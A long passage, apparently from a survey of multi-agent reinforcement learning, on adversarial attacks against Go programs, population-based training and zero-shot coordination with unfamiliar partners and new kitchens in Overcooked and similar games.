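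The transformer experiment tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board and might misjudge a large ring. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program may rarely explore unusual positions when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. The ring attack would then result from training with too narrow a partner, but confirming this would take an equally strong program trained against more varied opponents.

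KataGo has since become stronger. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. A new attacker might still be able to beat them. The ratings on KataGo's training site come only from games between KataGo networks, so they could miss a weakness that all the networks share. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's creator, says that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

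Training against more varied opponents has helped in smaller games. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents to play a version of laser tag in which the tagged player loses a point. The agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents that differed only in their random seeds. Attackers needed almost twice as much training to get ahead of an agent from the largest population as they did for one trained by self-play.

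That protection took 81 times as much training as self-play, because all 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent did. It was also temporary, since attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while attackers facing self-play agents became unstable and got worse. In a simpler game about reaching a hidden target, two opponents gave as much protection as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows.

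### When specialising is right

The Go attacker is an extreme case of overfitting to a fixed partner. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its training still achieved the researchers' goal of beating one frozen program, and learning to beat amateurs would not have helped with that.

Specialising is correct whenever the opponent is fixed. A rock-paper-scissors player who will only meet someone who plays rock should always play paper, and its exploitability doesn't matter because nobody will exploit it. Specialising can also be correct when the opponent is uncertain. If the opponent plays rock with probability r and otherwise plays scissors, the worst case for paper, then always playing paper earns 2r − 1 on average. That is better than choosing each move with equal probability,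 which earns 0, as long as r is above one half.

An agent that can tell its opponents apart can play differently against each one. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against strong rivals, its own earlier versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. The aim is to profit from weak play without becoming an easy target for strong players. The agent has to play each opponent long enough to recognise its habits, and the opponent can still change them afterwards. The Go attacker could not adjust during a match, and after KataGo's training changed, it needed another 1,155 GPU-days of training to win regularly again.

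## Tests with unfamiliar partners and with people

Researchers trained the Go attackers to find the play that KataGo handled worst. But a cooperative agent is more likely to fail with a partner who is trying to help but has different habits. To test for this, researchers pair the agent with each member of a pool of partners it never met in training, in a game it already knows. The agent gets no practice with them first, so the test measures zero-shot coordination. Swapping partners between training runs is a narrower version of this test, because all the partners come from one algorithm. A held-out pool can also contain scripted players, agents trained in other ways, models that imitate people, and people.

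Most of these tests use *Overcooked*, in which both cooks get the same reward for each soup they deliver. The kitchen is the same in training and testing, so a drop in score comes from the change of partner.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used this game to demonstrate the problem. Self-play agents coordinated well with each other but poorly with people. The researchers also recorded pairs of people playing and trained a network to copy their moves, a technique called behavioural cloning. A new agent trained with this network as its partner did better with people than the self-play agents had. The drawback is that somebody has to record people playing every new game.

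### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, looked for a way to do without the recordings. Their method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Qu and colleagues later tried in their own kitchen. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives a pool of 96 partners.
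3. Freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it at random.

Agents trained from different random seeds learn different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. Copies saved earlier in training add a range of skill levels and require no extra training.

Strouse and colleagues tested the result in five kitchens with three held-out pools. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

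| Held-out partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Same method without the early copies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The untrained partners are an easy test for the full method, because a third of its training pool is agents like them. The imitation of people is a more informative test, since neither version trained with human data. Leaving out the early copies cuts that score by more than half, even though the agent still trains with 32 separately trained partners. All 32 are skilled, so the agent presumably never had to make up for a partner's mistakes.

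The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a shuffled series of agents, and after every two games said which partner they preferred. Teams of a person and a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup overall than teams with self-play agents, agents from a population that had learned together, or agents trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to all the others.

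The agents' movements suggest why. In kitchens with two pots, people and Fictitious Co-Play agents used each pot about equally often, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant complained of partners that "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

### When every partner fetches the onions

Five years later, Fictitious Co-Play is a standard baseline, and harder tests have exposed its weaknesses. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) paired agents with scripted partners in four games. In the first, two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. In the second, they must collect food together, and in the third, they can catch rabbits alone or stags together. The fourth is *Overcooked*. The table gives the reward each agent earned with its worst partner, averaged over five training runs.

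| Training partners | Landmarks | Foraging | Rabbits and stags | *Overcooked* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| MEP: pool rewarded for varied actions | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi: pool with incompatible conventions | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen pool | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

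In *Overcooked*, the agents in the first two rows almost never put an onion in a pot. Teiletche and colleagues found that most partners in the training pools specialised in fetching onions. The new agent had rarely needed to fetch them itself, so it was helpless with a partner who didn't. Qu and colleagues saw much the same with their own Fictitious Co-Play pool, in a kitchen where agents also saved effort by standing still.

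If effort is penalized, adding a few idle partners to the pool may not be enough to make an agent work. In the work-or-rest game, an agent that can't tell its partners apart should still rest when a third of them always rest, because the share that always work, two-thirds, is above the break-even point of 0.6.

PopGen builds its pool of partners from descriptions of behaviour. A language model writes many descriptions, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot, then selects the best and turns each into a short program. A second model checks from the program's play whether it behaves as described, and a third suggests corrections. The learner is an ordinary PPO agent that trains with these programs, and it is paired more often with the ones it does badly with. In *Overcooked*, the learner divided its work almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, scooping soup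 and serving.

When the partner pool contained only one or two distinct behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst-partner score rose sharply.

The *Overcooked* result is less secure than it looks in the table. The standard deviation across the five runs was 44.6, larger than the average of 31.2, so one or two good runs must account for most of that average. PopGen's lead in the foraging game is also well within the variation between runs. The failures of the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play pools are clearer, because those agents scored zero in every run of two games. Teiletche and colleagues did not test any of the agents with people.

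### Partners with places to avoid

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that the usual ways of making partners diverse are inadequate. Different random seeds can produce partners that behave much alike, and adding randomness makes partners erratic without giving them a coherent alternative way to play. In their first example, four agents start at the centre of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own partners and 236 with partners from other runs.

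State blocking makes a partner take a different route by penalising it for going near a chosen situation, s̃. The partner's reward at each step becomes

R − α / (distance from s̃ + ε),

where R is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If s̃ has a cook standing on the left side of the kitchen, for example, the partner will learn to walk round the right. The program keeps changing s̃, and tells the partner which situation to avoid. The learner doesn't know what its partner is avoiding and receives only the ordinary reward. It trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself.

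Some situations, such as picking up an onion, are unavoidable. A partner that must never enter them isn't much use, and training with it might teach the learner bad habits. The program therefore estimates how much reward the team loses when a situation is forbidden, and gradually becomes less likely to forbid those where the loss is large.

In the four-goal game, agents trained this way scored 982 with their own partners and 957 with partners from other runs. In an *Overcooked* kitchen called Counter Circuit, they scored 246 with their own partners and 168 with partners from other runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents did no worse when their partners changed, but their scores were lower in both cases, at 103 and 107. State-blocking agents trained without the restricted partners scored only 38 with partners from other runs, and those trained without copies of themselves scored 69.

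Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play with the agents, without telling them which method had produced which agent. The state-blocking agents scored highest in all five kitchens, caused the fewest collisions per delivery and were rated best for smooth teamwork. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but followed the official versions of the others, which may account for part of its lead. State blocking is also a way of making partners more diverse, so these results are evidence against the older pools, not against diversity.

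### Partners with human reflexes

Another way to vary partners is to give them human limitations. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The learner controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

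The partners see the spacecraft after a delay of roughly 80 to 110 milliseconds and need another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key. They then have to pause before acting again, and they miss small changes in speed and tilt. These limits vary by partner within ranges taken from research on human reactions. Each partner learns to fly under its own limits and is then frozen. The learner trains with a pool of 45 of these partners.

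The limits did make the partners more like people. In a pilot with 20 volunteers, people pressed the side thrusters an average of 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited agents and 6.12 for ordinary agents. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the limited agents were closer to people than the ordinary ones were. Their distance from people was still about three and a half times the distance between two random halves of the volunteers.

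The main experiment compared four ways of training the learner: with the limited partners, with Fictitious Co-Play, in a large population whose members trained with one another, and with one partner that learned alongside it. Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested all of them with 15 unfamiliar partners of each kind, in 96,000 games total. Ten agents per method is unusually many for this kind of test, so one lucky training run is much less likely to decide the result.

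| Learner's training | Partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Other kinds, leaving out the limited partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 266.6 |
| Large population | 277.9 | 242.9 | 268 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 258 |
| One learning partner | 242.7 | 222.7 | 247 |

The researchers note that only the first method did better with other kinds of partner than with its own. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the limited partners were the hardest for every agent. An agent trained with them therefore has a low score with its own kind of partner, while the other agents are scored with them only in the second column. The last column, calculated from the published averages, leaves out the limited partners. Without them, the large-population agents lose only about 10 points when the kind of partner changes, and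 the Fictitious Co-Play agents about 22. When Simmons and colleagues compared methods on the same partners, training with human limits was no better or worse than the large population or Fictitious Co-Play.

### One response for everyone

When the pool is varied, the agent also has to work out which kind of partner it has. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a guessing game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Each Alice has her own code for matching signals to numbers. Bob can guess the number, which scores 1 point if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong, or decline and score nothing. He sees the number at the end of each of the 16 rounds.

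If all the codes are equally common, a Bob who ignores earlier rounds guesses right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average, so he does better to decline every time. A Bob with a memory can earn about 13 points by declining until he has seen three different signals and their numbers, guessing whenever a signal he knows comes up, and working out the fourth by elimination. But his memory only helps once he has learned several skills, and declining is easy to learn, so training can get stuck on always declining. In the experiment, a single agent trained with the whole pool fell further behind as the pool grew.

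Ni and colleagues instead sort the partners into groups according to how well they play with each other's teammates, and train a specialist agent for each group. During a game, a separate network predicts what the partner intends to do, and the agent switches to the specialist for the most similar group. This method also beat a single agent in *Overcooked*, by a margin that grew with the size of the partner pool.

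Agents can learn to recognise partners without such a network. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, the agents could use an extra action to tell their partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of a game, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at one task with one that was fast at the other, and soup production dropped and then recovered.

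Agents that trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign tasks remembered much less about those partners. Their memories held less information about the partner's speed than even those of agents trained with only one partner. Knowing that a partner is slow with onions is most useful to an agent that can assign it a different task.

The "only" in the title is a slight overstatement, since the classifiers also improved during the game for agents that couldn't assign tasks. In another experiment, agents could see only their own square and what they were carrying. Their partners did a single job, with varying competence, so there was no work to divide. These agents still delivered 9.43 soups per game with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner. It is unclear how far the main result extends to human partners, who wouldn't always do what the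 agent told them.

### Policies written as code

The most radical change to the learner is to stop training it by trial and error with partners. Chirra and colleagues gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could run their programs and revise them, but had no access to the game's source code or the internet. The researchers asked for a program that would cooperate with independently written partners, but each model could test its program only with partners it had written itself. The finished program ran without the language model.

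The researchers generated six programs with each model and swapped partners between them. The table gives the scores after the swap in the six *OvercookedV2* kitchens.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
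| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The two Test-Time kitchens require partners to agree on a convention during the game. The programs signal their plan, check whether the partner follows it, and change their approach if it doesn't. Programs written by different models also worked well together, including pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

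The instructions made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible score in self-play, the stronger models wrote programs that scored better with their own partners, but whose scores fell further after a partner swap. More capable models are therefore better at overfitting to their partners when the objective rewards it.

Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for these results, because the programs also did well in two newly designed kitchens. The models might have read about the original six during training. Both Claude models could name all six, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and none of the models could reproduce a layout. A shared background probably helps, since models that learned from similar text may tend towards the same conventions. The researchers point out that human strangers rely on shared understanding too.

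In Hanabi, the programs were weaker than the best neural networks when paired with their own kind, but better at following other people's conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the bot that follows written human conventions. After the model had read a description of those conventions, its programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scored with its own kind. The description made no consistent difference with the bots that had learned from human games.

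Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as one of these programs. The best version scored 24.14 with partners from other runs, 21.75 with the bots trained on human games and 21.97 with the convention-following bot. They didn't test any of these agents with people.

### Average, worst partner and rare situations

The ranking of two agents can depend on how researchers summarise their scores. Suppose a test pool has nine partners who fetch onions and one who only serves soup. An agent that never touches onions scores 100 with each of the nine and 0 with the tenth, so its average is 90 and its worst score is 0. An agent that adapts scores 80 with everyone. The first agent ranks higher by average score, but the second ranks higher by worst score. If half the partners the first agent meets after deployment only serve soup,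 its average falls to 50, below the second agent's 80.

The worst-partner score doesn't depend on how common each partner is. However, one partner that can't play at all gives every agent a bad score, and adding partners to the pool can never raise the score. Reporting both the average and the worst-partner score, as Teiletche and colleagues do, reveals a total failure that a good average could hide.

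Neither number measures how the agent handles rare situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where they check small pieces of a program one at a time. Each test puts the agent in a particular situation and checks whether it responds sensibly. For example, if the partner is already holding a plate and a pot still needs an onion, the agent should fetch the onion. Some tests vary the kitchen's state, some vary the partner, and some require the agent to remember what the partner did earlier.

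Starting training games from a wider range of situations raised the agents' unit-test scores, but their average reward with 20 imitations of people stayed the same or fell. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A failed test shows the designer a specific fault to fix, but the tests only cover faults that somebody thought to look for.

### Time to adjust

Zero-shot scores also ignore what happens after the first game. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, let Hanabi agents keep learning with an unfamiliar partner and measured how much they lost along the way. Their adaptation regret after T games is

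regret = T × C* − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where C* is the best possible score and C₁ to C_T are the agent's expected scores in each game. In Hanabi, C* is 25.

An agent that scores 15 in every game has a regret of 10 per game, or 1,000 after 100 games. Another agent might start at 5, improve steadily to 25 over the first 50 games and stay there. Its regret would reach about 500 after 50 games and then stop growing. The second agent is the better partner over enough games, despite its lower zero-shot score.

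None of the agents in the experiment learned nearly that fast. They needed millions of games of Hanabi to adapt to partners trained by other methods. One used off-belief learning, a leading zero-shot method that avoids private conventions by interpreting earlier moves as if a fixed random player had made them. With the most varied set of partners, it started level with an ordinary independent learner and eventually overtook it, but it was behind after 20,000 games, which is already more than a person would play while a partner adapted.

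The researchers warn that regret combines how well an agent starts with how fast it learns, so they also report scores at several points. The partners in their tests stayed fixed, whereas a person would adapt while the agent learned.

### Whether the test partners resemble real ones

A test pool can favour the wrong method if it doesn't resemble the partners an agent will eventually have. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ZSC-Eval*, compared the rankings that different pools gave to five training methods in *Overcooked* with the ranking from games with people. These are the results for Counter Circuit:

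| Training method | People | ZSC-Eval's pool | Imitation of people | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP: partners with hidden preferences | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE: a pool that evolves during training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Anyone who had tested only with self-play agents would have chosen COLE, which came fourth with people. Self-play agents often resemble the partners that the methods train with, so testing with them favors agents that have only learned to handle that type of partner. The self-play pool did better in the other kitchen in this comparison, with a correlation of 0.70, but the imitation of people and ZSC-Eval's pool both reached 0.90.

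Wang and colleagues build their pool by giving partners extra rewards for particular actions, such as picking up a dish, on top of the reward for soup. They train a best response to each partner, then choose partners whose best responses differ, because two cooks can act differently and still need the same help. They divide the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response, so that fast partners don't dominate the average. If the agent makes 3 soups with a slow cook and the best response makes 4, the agent scores 0.75. If it makes 10 soups with a fast cook and the best response makes 20, it scores 0.5.

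By this measure, existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training pools also helped less with experts, which suggests that the added training partners are mostly moderately skilled.

The perfect correlation in Counter Circuit isn't strong evidence for this pool, because with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. The designers also have to choose by hand which actions partners might prefer, and could miss some that matter to people. The comparison is better evidence against relying on self-play agents as test partners, because it shows how much a familiar type of partner can distort the ranking.

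Tests with people avoid the problem of imitation, but they are expensive and usually short. The games in the studies by Strouse and colleagues and Kang and colleagues lasted a minute each, which is long enough to show collisions and idle partners but too short to reveal much about rare situations or how two players adjust over weeks. It also matters whether researchers ask people about their partners, because scores can miss differences that people notice. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as much soup with agents from a co-trained population as with agents trained on an imitation of people, but they clearly preferred the agents trained on the imitation. Nekoei and colleagues cite a similar result from Hanabi, where people scored equally well with a rule-based agent and a learned one but trusted the rule-based agent more.

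Simmons and colleagues plan to check their rankings with human players. In their next study, 100 people will play *Lunar Lander* alone and with agents from all four training methods, and the researchers will compare the results to those from the 96,000 games with artificial partners.

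## New environments and more players

Nearly all the partner tests so far kept the map and the number of players the same as in training. A household robot would have to cook with strangers in kitchens it has never seen, sometimes with several people at once. Moving the pots or adding cooks can expose habits that changing the partner doesn't reveal. It can also lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its partner.

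### What an agent can memorise on one map

The learner's average reward on map m is J(π₁, π₂; m). An agent that trains with one partner in one kitchen maximises J(π₁, π₂*; m*), where the partner π₂* and the map m* are fixed. Suppose the pot always stands next to the third square from the left. The rules "walk to the third square and drop the onion" and "walk to the pot and drop the onion" then produce the same moves and the same reward throughout training, but only the second still works if someone moves the pot.

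An agent can memorise timing too. If the partner always clears the doorway on the fifth step, the learner can walk through on the sixth without checking that it is clear. If a different partner is one step late, the two collide, and a learner that follows a memorised sequence will be one square behind where it should be for the rest of the sequence.

A poor score in a new kitchen has at least two possible explanations. The agent may depend on its partner's habits, or it may be unable to cook in that kitchen at all. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the partner and the kitchen separately as well as together.

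### Varying levels and partners separately

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) studied both kinds of diversity in four games. Six agents harvest apples that regrow only near other apples, eight agents find their way through narrow streets, two agents cook in a version of *Overcooked*, and two teams of two play capture the flag.

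In the first set of experiments, each agent trained with copies of itself on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels. The researchers then tested it on 100 levels it had never played. In all four games, the gap in performance between training levels and new levels shrank as the number of training levels grew, and it had almost disappeared by 1,000.

In capture the flag, training on more levels made agents better on new levels but eventually worse on a familiar one. McKee and colleagues rated the agents with the Elo system from chess. On new levels, the rating rose from 258 for agents with one training level to 1,369 for agents with 10,000. On a level that all the agents had trained on, it peaked at 1,245 for agents with 100 training levels and fell to 1,124 for those with 10,000.

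The second set of experiments used a single level and varied the number of agents that learned together, from one to eight (or sixteen in capture the flag). The researchers measured how varied a population was by estimating how often two of its members would choose different actions in the same situation, though they acknowledge that different actions don't always amount to different strategies. Larger populations were more varied in every game, but they produced better agents only in *Overcooked* and capture the flag. In the apple and traffic games, agents that trained with copies of themselves did just as well. The traffic result resembles the earlier one for self-play driving agents.

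Oddly, in the apple game, an agent with one training level did best in a group whose members had trained on 10,000, and an agent with 10,000 training levels did worst in a group whose members had trained on one. This could be free-riding. The group does better if everyone leaves some apples to regrow, so a greedy agent gains most when the others show restraint. But the scores alone don't show which agents left apples to regrow.

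The study varied partners on only one level, so it couldn't show whether the two kinds of variety work better together. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) built *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* to test agents with new partners and new kitchens at the same time. Agents train in generated kitchens and are tested in the five standard *Overcooked* kitchens, which are new to them.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried several algorithms that choose which kitchens an agent should practise in, since many random kitchens teach it little. Most did badly, and only PAIRED combined with a network made up of several specialised parts had some success. In PAIRED, a second program learns to design kitchens that suit the cooks' current ability. The researchers also found that policies that coped better with new kitchens cooperated better with new partners.

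### Self-play in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether varied environments could replace varied partners altogether. Their agents train by self-play, but the map changes from one episode to the next. The aim is to

choose π to maximise the average of J(π, π; m) over maps m.

The first test was a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn 3 points per step while they stand on different green squares. Every step subtracts 1 point. On the basic map, both squares are equally far from both agents, so the agents have to agree on who goes to which square, as in the corridor.

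Ordinary self-play agents from different runs coordinated badly. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play learned to respond to a new partner on the basic map, but they failed when the squares moved. The cross-environment agents trained with random starting points and random squares, never on the basic map, but still scored 0.931 out of 1 on it with partners from other runs. A perfect partner would need three steps to arrive, then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for 191 of a possible 200, or 0.955.

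Changing the map helps an agent with new partners, probably because a habit such as "I go up and you go down" works on only some maps. On many random maps, one agent is closer to one of the squares. Both agents can see this, so they can agree on who goes to which square without having met.

For *Overcooked*, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens by placing the onions, plates, pots and serving points at random and sometimes rotating the room. They trained agents for 3 billion steps and tested them in the five standard kitchens, which the generator never produced. After partner swaps, the cross-environment agents did better than agents trained with ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which adds random moves to the training partner and learns to predict what it will do. The agents from all three other methods had trained in the test kitchens.

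In 100 more generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues attribute this to memorised sequences, such as walking to the third square from the left. The zero scores are strong evidence that the agents overfit to a kitchen, but not that they overfit to a partner, because an agent that can't make soup would fail with any partner.

The test kitchens were also not entirely new to the cross-environment agents. The generator takes its walls from the same five standard kitchens, so the agents had trained in those rooms with the equipment moved around. This may partly explain why they did so much better than the agents in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, whose generator also varied the walls. Jha and colleagues point to another difference: the earlier generator could produce kitchens where nobody could make soup.

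Extra training in one kitchen improved the agents' scores there and lowered them in the 100 generated kitchens. In the small game, a version of the agent without memory of earlier steps never learned to earn a positive reward.

The researchers then had 80 people play in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher with people than ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than E3T agents. But people found the cross-environment agents the most adaptable and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents' willingness to adapt can lower their scores, because an agent that goes along with a person's bad plan shares the result.

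### New partners in new places

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which varied environments were not enough. Two agents move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only when both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers tested every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal positions.

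All the methods did well when the partner and the goal positions were familiar. Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal positions were new. Cross-environment self-play handled new goal positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When the partner and the positions were both new, it scored about half as much as the researchers' own method, which trains with varied partners and maps.

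A convention can persist across maps if it applies to all of them. Suppose one agent always goes to the upper goal and another to the left-hand one. Each does perfectly when paired with a copy of itself, wherever the goals are. If the goals' positions are random, the upper goal is also the left-hand one half the time, so the two agents meet on half the maps. This matches the experiment's "about half", but the real agents may have had other conventions, and the match may be a coincidence.

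Cross-Environment Co-Play extends Fictitious Co-Play to many maps. The partners in the frozen pool and the agent that learns from them all train across generated maps, so the agent learns to maximise the average of J(π₁, π₂; m) over partners and maps. For *Overcooked*, the pool held early, middle and late copies of six self-play agents, 18 partners in all.

### Predicting what happens next

Learning about many partners and many maps at once is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues give the agent a second task. A network with memory compresses everything the agent has observed into a list of numbers, z. One part of the program uses z to choose an action. Another uses z and that action to predict the next state of the game, and its error is

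loss = −log p(next state | z, own action).

Training maximises reward minus λ times this loss, where λ sets how much the prediction matters. Suppose the partner is standing at the pot with an onion. Predicting that the pot will contain one more onion a moment later requires predicting that the partner will drop it in. So to predict well, the network has to learn something about both the kitchen and the partner.

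Without the prediction task, agents did clearly worse with partners from other runs. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess from z whether a partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was better than chance and improved during the game. When they tried it on people, its estimates loosely matched how much *Overcooked* experience the players reported.

The agents also acted on this information. In one situation, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. An agent carrying an onion tended to put it in the right-hand pot, which was closer, when its partner was well trained, but tended to go to the upper pot and complete that soup when its partner was a beginner. An agent that has learned to leave the last onion to its partner would be much less useful to a beginner.

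Zhang and colleagues used Jha and colleagues' kitchen generator and again kept the five standard kitchens out of training. In those five kitchens, their method beat every other method tested, both after partner swaps and with agents that imitate people. In 100 more kitchens new to all the agents, methods trained in only one kitchen failed, and the new method did better than cross-environment self-play.

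In the final test, 73 people each played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in one of two standard kitchens. The new agents scored highest. People also rated them more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others.

The human study left out E3T, which had scored best with people in the earlier paper, so it doesn't show which of the two is better. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, so six partners and a learner need about seven times as much experience as one self-play agent. Cross-environment self-play might have narrowed the gap with a larger network and the same total training.

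The partners in the pool were no more varied than those of two competing methods. On a scale where zero means all the partners act alike, they scored 0.299 in the standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play pool and 0.429 for CoMeDi, which deliberately trains partners with incompatible conventions. The advantage over those methods therefore probably came from the variety of kitchens, the prediction task or both.

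### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers find that varied kitchens help agents work with new partners in *Overcooked*, but they differ on whether varied partners provide any further benefit. Jha and colleagues also combined the two by training E3T agents across many kitchens with partners set to be half random. In the five standard kitchens, the score after a partner swap fell from 130.51 to 28.21.

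The type of partner is the most likely reason for the different results. As Kang and colleagues pointed out, a partner that moves at random has no coherent way of playing. Frozen agents from separate runs each have a coherent way of playing, and the learner can get used to it. In one kitchen, for example, some of the partners that Zhang and colleagues trained preferred to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise.

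Training time probably mattered as well. Agents with half-random partners reached only about half the training reward of the ordinary cross-environment agents after the same amount of training, and Jha and colleagues suggest they needed larger networks and more time. The prediction task is a less convincing explanation, since E3T already includes a network that predicts the partner's actions.

Jha and colleagues made a harder version of their small game by adding two pink squares, which let the agents earn the reward on either colour. On the basic map, the cross-environment agents scored 0.404 with new partners in this version, compared with 0.931 in the original. They still beat Fictitious Co-Play, which scored 0.251, but moving the squares around no longer determined which plan the agents should follow. The game with two goals has the same problem.

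If this account is right, varied maps remove conventions that depend on particular places, but varied partners are needed to remove conventions that work everywhere. Researchers could test this by training agents in both small games with copies of themselves, with half-random partners, and with a frozen pool of partners. They would run each of these with and without the prediction task, and give every version the same total amount of training. The frozen pool should help most in the game with two goals and least in the original game with green squares.

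### How extra players can hide laziness

Adding players changes how much an idle player matters. For example, a team could be drawn at random from a large pool in which half the players always work and half always rest. The team succeeds if it has enough workers.

| Players in the team | Workers needed | Chance of success | Loss in that chance if one particular worker rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
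| 4 | 1 | 15/16 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5/16 | 3/8 |

Half the players in the pool are idle in every row of the table. A team of four that needs one worker nearly always has one, so the idle players barely affect its score. If the task needs three workers, teams of four from the same pool fail more than two-thirds of the time. Researchers therefore can't measure laziness from a change in score after adding players unless they also know how many workers the task needs.

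The last column matters during training. In the work-or-rest game, working lowers a player's reward by 0.4. With one partner from this pool, working raises the chance of success by 1/2, so the best response is to work. With three teammates and a job that needs only one worker, working raises the chance by only 1/8, so the best response is to rest.

Training in a larger team can produce a larger share of resters. With four players and a job for one, one player working while three rest is an equilibrium. If many such teams trained separately and a researcher then mixed their members, a random team of four would contain at least one worker only 68% of the time, compared with 75% for mixed pairs. The larger teams do worse because their training produced three resters for every worker.

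### Four robots, then ten

Qu and colleagues changed the number of players in a simulated warehouse, where robots fetch requested goods and avoid each other. They trained teams of four with independent PPO and with SRPO, their risk-averse method, running each ten times. They then tested the policies in larger teams, including teams of ten.

All four robots in a team ran the same policy, and each saw only part of the warehouse. In each round of SRPO training, one robot chosen at random played the adversary. In tests with unfamiliar partners, two robots used a policy from one training run and the other two used a policy from another.

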